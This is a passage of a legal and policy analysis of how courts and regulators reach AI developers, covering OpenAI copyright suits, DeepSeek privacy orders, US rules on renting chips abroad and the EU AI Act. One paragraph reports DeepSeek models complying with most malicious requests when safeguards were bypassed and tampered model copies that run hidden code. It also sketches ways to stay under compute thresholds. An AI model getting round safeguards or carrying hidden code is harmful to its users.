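This success depended on OpenAI losing the argument about location. If the judge had accepted that the Indian Act did not cover training in America, he would have had no reason to apply the Act's fair dealing exception. ANI might then have sued in the United States, where the courts apply a different test called fair use. A company that argues a country's law does not cover its training may therefore be trying to avoid a law that would have protected it.

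The same could happen in Ontario, where *CCH* is binding, though Canadian courts have not yet decided whether training is fair dealing. Geist, who opposes a proposal to make Canadian developers ask permission before training on copyrighted works, thinks the Delhi ruling shows that existing Canadian law can handle the question. The Ontario publishers may have better evidence of commercial harm than ANI did, so the result could differ.

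### Why Getty's claim ended differently

The English court also declined to accept the location defence before trial and let Getty's training claim proceed. The Ontario and Delhi rulings come from similarly early stages, when a claimant needs only an arguable or apparently good case. Getty dropped the training claim after documents had been disclosed and witnesses questioned, a stage that neither case against OpenAI has reached.

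Evidence mattered more in London than in Ontario or Delhi because Getty claimed that someone had downloaded its pictures in the UK, and the claim ended when the trial produced no proof of this. The Canadian publishers relied on scraping from Canadian websites and sales to Canadians, and ANI relied on a chain of events that could begin in India and end in America. Neither case depended on finding a training computer in the country where it was brought. Evidence that OpenAI's servers were in the United States could not refute either case, so the disputes became about law.

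Getty also had less to connect the training with Britain once it dropped its claim about the pictures that Stable Diffusion generated. The Delhi judge used ANI's output claim, which was still pending, to keep the training claim in India, but a British judge would have had no such claim to rely on.

The statutes differ too. India's section 62(2) let ANI sue in its home court, a provision Getty did not need because it was suing an English company. The British Act is more explicit than the Indian one about where copyright applies. Section 16 gives the owner the exclusive right to do certain acts, including copying, "in the United Kingdom". The Indian definition of copyright lists the reserved acts without saying where they must take place, although another section limits the Act as a whole to India. In Canada, the limit that matters most to OpenAI comes from judicial decisions such as *Sirius*,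 which an Ontario court could decline to follow.

The Delhi argument would therefore be hard to use in London. A claimant would have to show that visiting a British website from abroad, or causing it to send a page, is itself one of the acts that section 16 reserves for the copyright owner. Getty's argument about imported articles avoided this difficulty.

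## DeepSeek in Italy and Germany: a developer that says it does not operate there

In Delhi, OpenAI accepted that it offered ChatGPT to users across India and argued about where it had trained the models. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek went further and told Italy's data protection authority that it had never entered the Italian market, although Italians were using its chatbot.

DeepSeek was founded in Hangzhou in 2023 and became widely known in January 2025 through R1, a model that it said matched OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost. Its free chatbot app soon led the download charts in the United States and Italy. The company had fewer than 200 employees and no office in the EU. The app and the website both sent what users typed to servers in China. DeepSeek also published the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone run, change or sell the model.

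### The Italian decision

The Italian authority, the Garante, wrote to two DeepSeek companies on 28 January 2025. The Garante gave them 20 days to explain what personal data they collected, where they got it, why they used it and on what legal basis, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. It also asked whether they stored the data in China and whether they had trained their models on personal data scraped from the web.

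The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The Garante's president told ANSA (2025), the Italian news agency, that he did not know whether his office had caused this. The companies then replied that they had removed the app themselves, that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

The Garante rejected this the next day in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). Officials had found that the website still worked and that existing users could log in. New registrations were restricted, but a notice on the site gave cyberattacks as the reason. The Garante concluded that the companies "unquestionably offer" the service to people in Italy, which brought them under the GDPR's market trigger.

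That conclusion is probably right, but the decision gives little reasoning for it. Under the GDPR's preamble, the company must intend to offer Europeans a service, and a website they can open is not enough to show this. Using their language is one sign of that intention. The Garante did not point to any such sign. It criticised DeepSeek for publishing its privacy policy only in English, which if anything suggests that the company had not prepared for Italian customers. The best evidence of intention was that the app had been in the Italian stores until the day before. German regulators later made a stronger case, because the app's store description was in German and people could use the chatbot in German.

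The Garante ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. It found that they had not answered its questions properly, had no representative in the EU, had not told users enough about how they used the data, and stored it in China without the required safeguards. It did not fine them, but warned that disobeying the order could lead to fines and criminal penalties.

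The order bound only the two DeepSeek companies and did not require Italian internet providers to block the website, though it is often called a ban. Whether Italians lost access therefore depended largely on DeepSeek. The Garante had issued a similar order against ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI made enough changes to have it lifted within weeks. The order against DeepSeek was still in force a year after it was issued, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a survey of how regulators had responded to the company.

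### A representative in Vienna

Without a European office, DeepSeek could also face all of the EU's national privacy regulators at once, while a company with a main office in the EU deals mostly with one. Regulators in Ireland, France, Greece, the Netherlands and several other countries soon began asking questions.

DeepSeek began to act as if the GDPR did apply. On 14 February 2025 it added a European section to its privacy policy, which listed users' rights and said that its servers were in China. On 21 May the Greek regulator ordered it to appoint a representative in the EU, and a week later DeepSeek named Prighter, a Vienna firm. The appointment is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's reply to Italy, since only companies covered by the GDPR need a representative.

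DeepSeek appointed a representative in Europe, which Clearview never did. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators may get faster results by enforcing specific duties like this one, where the breach is obvious and the remedy is clear. But this duty was also easy to meet. A representative gives regulators an address in Europe, but does not hold DeepSeek's money or control its servers.

Changes to the service itself were more limited. DeepSeek's policy now gives Europeans the right to refuse the use of their data for training, though Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, doubts that regulators can easily check whether the company respects it. He also found that DeepSeek had not offered to store Europeans' data outside China. In its privacy policy of 10 February 2026, DeepSeek (2026) still names the Hangzhou company as responsible for the data.

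### Berlin's notices to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025, Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, told DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these.

Kamp then turned to the companies that distribute the app. On 27 June she reported it as illegal content to Apple Distribution International and Google Ireland, which run the app stores (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). Both have offices and money in the EU, and either could remove the app from its German store without DeepSeek's help.

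Kamp used article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The article requires platforms to let people report illegal content and to decide promptly on each report. The platform makes the decision even when the report comes from a regulator. By August Google had said that it did not intend to remove the app and Apple had not answered, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*.

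Both had refused by the end of the year, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*. The office planned to use the stores' internal complaints procedure, in which the stores would review their own decisions. If necessary, it would then go to an out-of-court dispute body, which cannot impose a binding settlement. A binding removal order would need some other legal power.

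The stores also had reason to hesitate, because Berlin's legal argument is open to dispute. Kamp said DeepSeek was breaking article 46 of the GDPR, which restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU. Christakis points to European Data Protection Board guidelines under which this restriction does not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from its users. A German who types a question into the app sends it directly to DeepSeek, so no company in Europe is exporting it.

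Berlin also objected to DeepSeek passing the data to Chinese processors, which are other companies that handle data on DeepSeek's behalf. That step could count as a transfer even if the user's own message does not, so Berlin has a partial answer to this problem. The Garante avoided the problem by relying on the GDPR's security rules instead.

Article 16 leaves app store staff to settle questions that privacy specialists can argue about for years. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* asks whether Apple and Google should judge complex GDPR disputes, and warns that an app could end up illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another. The stores' refusals avoided that split, but left two American companies to decide whether Berlin's view of European law had any practical effect.

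### South Korea, where DeepSeek cooperated

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, also contacted DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek had no representative there either, but it admitted that it had not properly considered Korean law when it launched worldwide. On 15 February it withdrew the app from Korean stores at the regulator's recommendation, though existing users could still use it.

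During the inspection, DeepSeek appointed a local representative, published a privacy policy in Korean, introduced age checks and let users keep their prompts out of training. The regulator had found that the company was sending the full text of prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a Chinese cloud company, without users' consent. DeepSeek stopped this on 10 April. The app returned to the stores on 28 April, about ten weeks after it had left, and the regulator planned to inspect the company at least twice a year.

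Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons for the difference. The Korean regulator had a record of tough enforcement and had once ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korean rules on local representatives were stricter than the EU's. And DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than any single European one.

The first two explanations are weaker than they seem. The order to destroy models came in a case about Kakao Pay, a Korean payments company that the regulator could act against within Korea, where DeepSeek had no such presence. Korea tightened its rules on representatives only in April 2025, after DeepSeek had done most of what the regulator wanted. The value of the market is a more plausible explanation, but there is no direct evidence of how the company weighed it.

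The regulators' demands also differed. DeepSeek could translate a policy, add an opt-out and stop sending prompts to one supplier without changing where it ran the service. Berlin wanted proof that data in China was protected to a standard equivalent to the EU's, including against access by the Chinese authorities, and a Chinese company can hardly promise that.

### The website, other hosts and downloaded weights

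Even if Apple and Google had agreed to Berlin's request, they would have closed only one of the ways to use DeepSeek's models.

| How people use the model | Where their prompts go | Effect of removing the app from stores | Who a European regulator could act against |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | China | No new downloads | Apple and Google |
| DeepSeek's website | China | None | Internet providers |
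| Another company's service | That company's servers | None | That company, if it operates or sells in Europe |
| Downloaded weights | The user's own computers | None | The user |

The website is the easiest of the other three to restrict, because a government with the necessary powers can order internet providers to block it. Some people will avoid the block by routing their connection through another country, but most will probably use a different chatbot.

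The Italian order covers only the service that DeepSeek itself provides, so it does not apply to a European company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers. This loophole is limited because the host has its own duties under the GDPR and does not need to send prompts to China. India's technology minister proposed local hosting in January 2025, saying that DeepSeek's model could run on Indian servers after security checks.

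Moving the model does not solve every problem. The Garante had asked whether DeepSeek trained on personal data scraped from the web, and a company that only hosts the finished model did not do the scraping. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, writing about AI training in general, says it may be impossible to remove someone's data from a language model without deleting or retraining the whole model. If the developer has published the model, every copy would have to be deleted or retrained. A regulator could ask Hugging Face to take down the weights, but that would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

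Anyone who downloads the weights also gets any weaknesses in the model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek's weights on local computers in 2025. Christakis reports that, when testers used well-known tricks to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's models complied with 94 to 100 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for the American models tested. Other researchers found altered versions of DeepSeek's models on Hugging Face that could run hidden code on the user's computer. A privacy order against the chatbot does not address either risk.

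The same American body found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960 per cent in the nine months after R1's release. Christakis and Raj take this as evidence that regulators had no visible effect on the company's growth worldwide. But the figure is global, and a European privacy regulator could not be expected to reduce downloads in Brazil or India. It also does not measure use, since one person may download a model many times and another may run a single copy for thousands of customers.

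DeepSeek use stayed low in Europe and North America, which Christakis and Raj attribute partly to the bans and warnings. The availability of ChatGPT and other American chatbots may be as large a reason. Microsoft, a competitor, estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus and 43 per cent in Russia. DeepSeek could therefore grow without European customers, which weakens any threat to exclude it from Europe.

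Governments have more control over the computers they own. In August 2025 the University of Idaho, following requirements from the US Department of Energy, banned DeepSeek's products, including its downloadable models, from devices the department owned. On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's tools from government systems. Kitson (2026), in *US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek*, reports that the order also covers other companies' applications built on DeepSeek's technology.

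An agency owns its equipment, so it can enforce such an order wherever DeepSeek is based. But it first has to know which products contain the model, and a supplier can build DeepSeek's weights into software sold under another name. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes these third-party uses as hard to track. The order does not apply to private computers or personal use.

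## Chinese developers renting American chips abroad: rules tied to computing power

Training a model as good as DeepSeek's takes thousands of specialised chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has used this advantage to slow Chinese developers down, by requiring a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. Until 19 November 2026, however, a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the rental needed no licence.

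### Shipping a chip and renting one

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls. They cover goods, software and technology, and apply when someone exports an item from the United States, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new user within a country. They also cover advanced chips that factories abroad make with American technology, so a sale from Taiwan to Malaysia can need an American licence.

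A customer in Beijing who rents time on a Malaysian server sends data and commands over the internet and gets results back, but no chip crosses a border or changes owner. BIS advised in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS also took the view that letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export if the foreigner could not download it.

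That position made sense when the worry was that someone would take a machine apart or install it in a weapon. In AI, the valuable product is the trained model, and a renter can copy its weights home when training ends.

In November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed a related loophole, which had let Chinese companies have chips delivered to foreign subsidiaries without a licence. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that exporters have since needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company, wherever it is located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under an American arms embargo that includes China. But this requirement depended on who received the chips, so a Malaysian firm with no Chinese parent could buy them and rent them to a Chinese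 customer.

### Documented rentals

Nobody has published a reliable total for the computing power that restricted users have rented. BIS did not give one when it announced its new rule, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes. Most of what is known comes from newspaper reports of individual deals.

In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal described four engineers who had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, probably about 2,400 chips in all, since such servers usually hold eight each. That November the newspaper reported that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought, for roughly $100 million, about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips intended for use by the Shanghai company INF Tech. The chips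 in both deals stayed outside China, and neither deal appears to have broken the rules of the time.

DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 Nvidia chips. A rental of this size would therefore be enough to train a strong model, though it is far smaller than the clusters of 100,000 chips or more that the largest American developers use.

Renting chips abroad is also different from smuggling them. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The Information, which also covered the new rule's preparation in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, has linked a former Megaspeed executive to more than $7 billion of Nvidia sales to China. That figure covers sales, so it doesn't measure how much Chinese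 companies rented.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

The first attempt was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024. Banks already carry out similar checks to prevent money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that, besides keeping records, cloud companies could verify what customers are doing and cut off those that break the rules.

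According to the paper, a cloud provider can probably use billing records and basic hardware data to estimate how much computing a customer has used and whether the work was large-scale training. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider cannot tell what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

The proposal would have applied to American cloud companies and the foreign firms reselling their services. A developer in Beijing could have avoided it by renting from a Malaysian company with its own data centre. *Governing Through the Cloud* had warned in general terms that AI work could move to countries with looser oversight unless many governments adopted the same scheme. The proposal was still not final when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

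The second attempt, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, came a week before Trump took office. It created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that treated countries differently according to how far Washington trusted them. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) lists its other main elements, including controls on the weights of closed models and security obligations for approved data centre operators. The rule would have dealt with rental indirectly, because if a large chip purchase in, for example, Malaysia needed American permission, the United States could have refused it or limited which customers the buyer could serve.

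Most companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

This reopened part of the gap that BIS had closed in 2023. The diffusion rule had restated some earlier requirements, and companies could not be sure which of these still applied. In guidance on 31 May 2026, BIS stated that exporters still needed a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. The law-firm note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the 2023 requirement as remaining in full force. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* instead says the administration had left such shipments possible for a year, and that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped. The guidance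 did not require data centres to stop using chips shipped during that year.

Meanwhile the administration was relaxing the controls on direct sales. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. Its conditions on remote access include checks on customers to prevent unauthorised use and a list of remote users with Chinese parent companies. But these conditions could apply only to sales that needed a licence, and a sale to an independent Malaysian company normally did not.

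The House of Representatives passed a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The bill would extend the export control statute to remote access, so that renting out a controlled chip could need a licence much as shipping one does. BIS wrote its November rule without waiting for this power, as a control on the chips that depends on what their owner does with them.

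### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It uses the term "super intelligence" throughout, because a presidential order now requires it in place of "artificial intelligence".

Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to certain companies. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape the rule by avoiding obvious questions. The rule also covers indirect access, such as a Chinese company renting through an intermediary.

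The obligation can also arise after delivery, if a data centre begins to supply significant computing power to such a company. The data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must then get a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that this applies even to a person who took no part in the original sale. Building the chip into a foreign product does not remove the obligation, however small the chip's share of the product's value.

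The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s. The 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would total seven or eight times the threshold.

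Suppose a Norwegian operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve European customers, and a year later agrees to rent 1,000 of them to the local subsidiary of a Shanghai company. Those 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP, so the operator needs an American licence before it starts the service. It needs the licence even though the chips do not move, the contract is between two companies in Norway, and the operator may never have dealt with the United States.

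An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between connected sites. The rule counts "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data so that they operate as one. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS could treat them as a single site, and whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from their other machines.

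As in the 2023 requirement, the ownership test is whether the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The Shanghai company's Norwegian subsidiary meets this test. Exporters, foundries and data centres must also investigate direct and indirect ownership or control by people in those places, which is a broader inquiry. If Chinese founders ran a start-up from Singapore with some Chinese investors, the data centre's checks would identify its shareholders, but they would not by themselves put its headquarters in China. A developer that moved its headquarters and parent company out of China might therefore fall outside the rule, at least until BIS looked at who really controlled it.

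BIS will review applications case by case, so a data centre may still get permission. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses which products to show an online shop's customers or which posts to show a social network's users. BIS believes these do not pose the same security threat.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS regards these countries as carrying a higher risk of diversion. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the required reports are filed, so an American cloud company can build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The rule also formally repeals the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

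The rule is already in effect, but BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the treatment of linked sites to be key issues. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which matters to any operator hoping to buy the next generation of chips.

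The legal status of earlier rentals is less clear. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about whether past arrangements with Chinese remote users were lawful. A data centre that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could reasonably reply that BIS had told the industry that supplying computing capacity was not subject to its regulations.

### Expected effects and objections

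Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign access to Nvidia chips, according to unnamed sources cited in "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (The Business Times, November 2026). This is one company's expectation about a complete loss of access, but the rule allows licences and smaller rentals.

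DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months on its 2,048 chips. The same run would take about five months on 760 rented chips of similar speed, so a threshold at this level slows the training of such a model but does not prevent it. The threshold is a much greater obstacle to training a frontier model. At 4×10^14 FLOP per second each, roughly what an H100 sustains in training, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

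A company could also rent computing power just under the threshold from each of several unconnected operators. It could not easily combine their chips for one large training run, but developers also need computing power for experiments and for serving customers, and much of that work can be split among operators.

The recommender exemption may be harder to police than the threshold. The same chips can rank videos and train a language model, and a company such as ByteDance, the Chinese company that founded TikTok, does both. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a provider can probably tell training from inference and measure the quantity of computing used. Identifying what kind of model a customer is training requires a finer distinction, and the customer has a reason to disguise it.

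Some objections concern how the government made the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Outside authorship does not make a rule invalid, but BIS officials will have to interpret and apply a text that others first drafted.

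Foreign governments' more basic objection is that the United States is deciding which customers a data centre in another country may serve. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Singapore responded more mildly and was reviewing the measure, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

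The dispute resembles the 1982 one over American pipeline sanctions, which the United States eventually stopped enforcing. The United States has a stronger position this time because foreign data centres need a continuing supply of chips. BIS is also threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in its control system. Governments that want their companies to get Nvidia's next chips therefore have a reason to help enforce the American rule, even if they dislike it.

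### Location, operator and maker

Regulators could use the same dependence on chips to oversee any frontier model, wherever its developer is from. Jurisdiction based on computing power can rest on any of three links, which give power to different governments. For a Chinese developer renting chips in Malaysia, they work as follows.

| Connecting factor | Government with the claim | What it can do | Main weakness |
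|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the data centre | Malaysia | Inspect the site, require records, order the operator to end the service | The developer can rent in another country |
| Operator of the data centre | The operator's home country | Order the company to identify, report or refuse customers | No effect if the operator is Malaysian, unless Malaysia acts |
| Maker of the chips | The United States | Make sales conditional on how buyers use the chips | Depends on the buyer wanting more American chips |

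The government of the country where a data center is located has the strongest enforcement power, because its officials can enter the building. But a developer can choose a country that has no interest in using that power and may want the investment more than it wants to supervise the customer.

The operator is harder to replace, because a few companies dominate the cloud business. If Microsoft owns the Malaysian data centre, the US government can give the company orders in the United States. Such an order can cover hardware installed years ago, whereas a traditional export control applies when someone ships a chip. Malaysia may object if the order conflicts with its own law.

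The third factor has the widest reach as long as American designs dominate the chip market. The November rule uses it to impose duties on operators with no other link to the United States. This leverage can weaken over time, because buyers who already have all the chips they need have less to lose by disobeying. Richardson and colleagues also warn that foreign companies may gradually turn to substitute technologies or supply chains outside American control.

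### Who operates the data centres

Richardson and colleagues compiled their catalogue of 775 foreign data centre projects to measure the second factor. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries. They used its answers only to find sources, and searched Google and industry databases where it returned nothing clear. They recorded 26 facts about each project, including its cost and operator, and reviewed the entries by hand. The projects, some only planned, were in 123 countries and worth $360 billion in total.

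Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so the team used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. It counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. By value, American companies operated 48 per cent of all projects and 56 per cent of those described as being for AI. Chinese companies operated 5 per cent of the total, and domestic companies, which governments usually have in mind when they talk about digital sovereignty, operated only 11 per cent.

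The team combined this with an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market analysis firm, that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48 per cent of the 46 per cent that is abroad, the United States has some legal authority over 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76 per cent of the total. The figure for AI data centres is 80 per cent.

The calculation's inputs are weak. It counts none of the 36 per cent of foreign investment with no known operator as American-operated. Applying the 75 per cent American share found among projects with a known operator to that investment would raise the total to about 88 per cent. But China discloses little about its data centres, so the sample probably understates capacity beyond American control. The initial question also asked about partnerships with large companies, which may have skewed the sample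 towards well-publicised deals with firms such as Microsoft and Amazon. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building. The study is good evidence that American operators matter in many countries, but the figure of 76 per cent could easily be wrong by ten points or more.

The team also found that, in every AI project where it could identify the graphics processors (the usual chips for training AI), they were American designs. The United States could therefore use the maker of the chips to regulate data centres whose operators it could not reach, including many in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa.

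### One training run in four countries

A government that relies on location can see only the computing on its territory. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips at a single site, each sustaining 4×10^14 FLOP per second. Together they perform 4×10^19 FLOP per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. A regulator with access to the site's records would see the whole run.

If the developer instead places 25,000 chips in each of four countries, the data centres in each country perform 2.5×10^25 FLOP in the same 29 days. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but a quarter of the 10^26 in California's and New York's laws. If the chips were split evenly among eleven countries, the data centres in each would perform about 9×10^24 FLOP, which is below all three thresholds.

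A law that counts all the training behind a model still covers the split run, wherever it took place, but compliance is hard to check. A developer might report a total of 9×10^25 FLOP, and no government could tell from its own records that the true figure was higher. The four governments would have to compare records, and each would need to know that the other three were involved.

Splitting the run would slow training, because chips training one model must exchange their results constantly and links between countries are much slower than cables inside a building. The developer could avoid most of this delay by using the countries in turn, training on 100,000 chips in the first for about a week, then copying the unfinished model to the second and continuing there. Each country would again account for 2.5×10^25 FLOP. Renting four very large data centres for a week each would be expensive and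 hard to keep secret, so the method is more plausible for a developer that already has sites in several countries.

The advantage of basing jurisdiction on the operator is that an American company operating all four data centres would have the complete records, and the United States could ask for them. The November rule avoids the problem differently, by measuring the capacity of the chips instead of the FLOP they perform over time. On the first day, 25,000 H100s would have about 33 times the threshold capacity. To use 100,000 H100s without anyone needing a licence, a Chinese developer would have to spread them over more than 130 unconnected data centres.

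A capacity threshold covers a customer with 1,000 chips whether it is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. That breadth may be tolerable when the rule applies only to customers from a few countries. Applied to AI developers in general, it would cover a very large number of companies that are far from the frontier.

### Distillation and computing after training

Training thresholds are based on the assumption that a more capable model needs more computation to train. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many questions, weakens this link. The smaller model acquires some of the stronger one's abilities without repeating most of its training. DeepSeek published several small models that it had trained this way on R1's output.

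If the strong model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the smaller one 10^24, a regulator that counts only the second run finds a model a hundred times below the higher threshold. Different companies can also carry out the two runs in different countries, and the second company needs only the first model's answers, which it can buy over the internet. Like renting chips, distillation can therefore let a company benefit from hardware in another country without receiving it. The Business Times names an American crackdown on distillation, alongside the chip rules, as a threat to Chinese developers.

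Developers can also build on earlier computation. *Beyond Training* describes them fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing components of existing models or expanding a model they already have. A law can deal with some of this by adding the earlier computation to the total, but the new model's developer may not know the figure if another company did the original training.

The remaining method moves computation from training to the time when people use the model. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and select the best. *Beyond Training* gives an illustrative example in which a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once would take only 10^24 in one that does much more work on each question. The training thresholds the paper reviews, including the EU's, attach no duties to this later computation.

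The November rule covers inference better, because its limit applies to chips whatever they are used for, and BIS expressly aims at running advanced models as well as training them. But inference is easier to spread out, because each question can go to a different data centre and the sites do not need to exchange results as they do in training. A Chinese company could serve its customers by renting fewer than 760 H100s from each of many unconnected operators.

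Checks by cloud companies also become harder. A training customer signs a large contract and uses thousands of chips for weeks, so the provider knows who it is. Requests to a finished model are numerous and often come from other software, and *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring them affects users' privacy far more than recording a training run does.

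## The EU AI Act: rules tied to the European market

The American rule on rented chips works because data centres around the world want to buy more chips. The EU designs few advanced AI chips, but it has about 450 million consumers, and its AI Act relies on developers wanting to sell to them. The Act entered into force in August 2024. It has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

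### Selling a system and selling a model

The Act treats AI systems separately from general-purpose AI models. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, while a general-purpose model can form part of many systems. Article 2 lists the links to the EU that make the Act apply, and only one of the main links mentions general-purpose models.

| What happens in the EU | Does it bring in an AI system? | Does it bring in a general-purpose model? |
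|---|---|---|
| A company places it on the market | Yes | Yes |
| A company puts it into service, including for its own use | Yes | No |
| A person or company based there uses it professionally | Yes, with duties for the user | No |
| Somebody uses its output, although it runs abroad | Yes | No |

A company, wherever it is based, places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Freshfields lists the Commission's examples, which include a public repository, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website and an API, through which customers' software sends requests to a model. An American or Chinese developer that publishes weights for anyone to download is therefore probably placing a model on the EU market, even if it has never dealt with a European customer.

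All providers (the Act's term for developers) of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. Most must also keep technical documentation. If a model carries "systemic risk", the provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Systemic risks include loss of control and cyber offence, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

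The Act presumes that a model is in this riskier group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The law firm WilmerHale (2025) explains that the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this, but may argue that its model does not pose systemic risks. The Commission can change the threshold and can also consider other facts, such as the number of parameters or the model's reach in the EU market.

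A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it places a model on the market, unless the model is open-source and carries no systemic risk. The representative keeps the documentation available for the AI Office and answers its questions. It must also resign and inform the Office if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, so it has more responsibility than the representative DeepSeek appointed under the GDPR. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects providers to have appointed a representative. He founded Prighter, the Vienna firm that DeepSeek chose as its GDPR representative.

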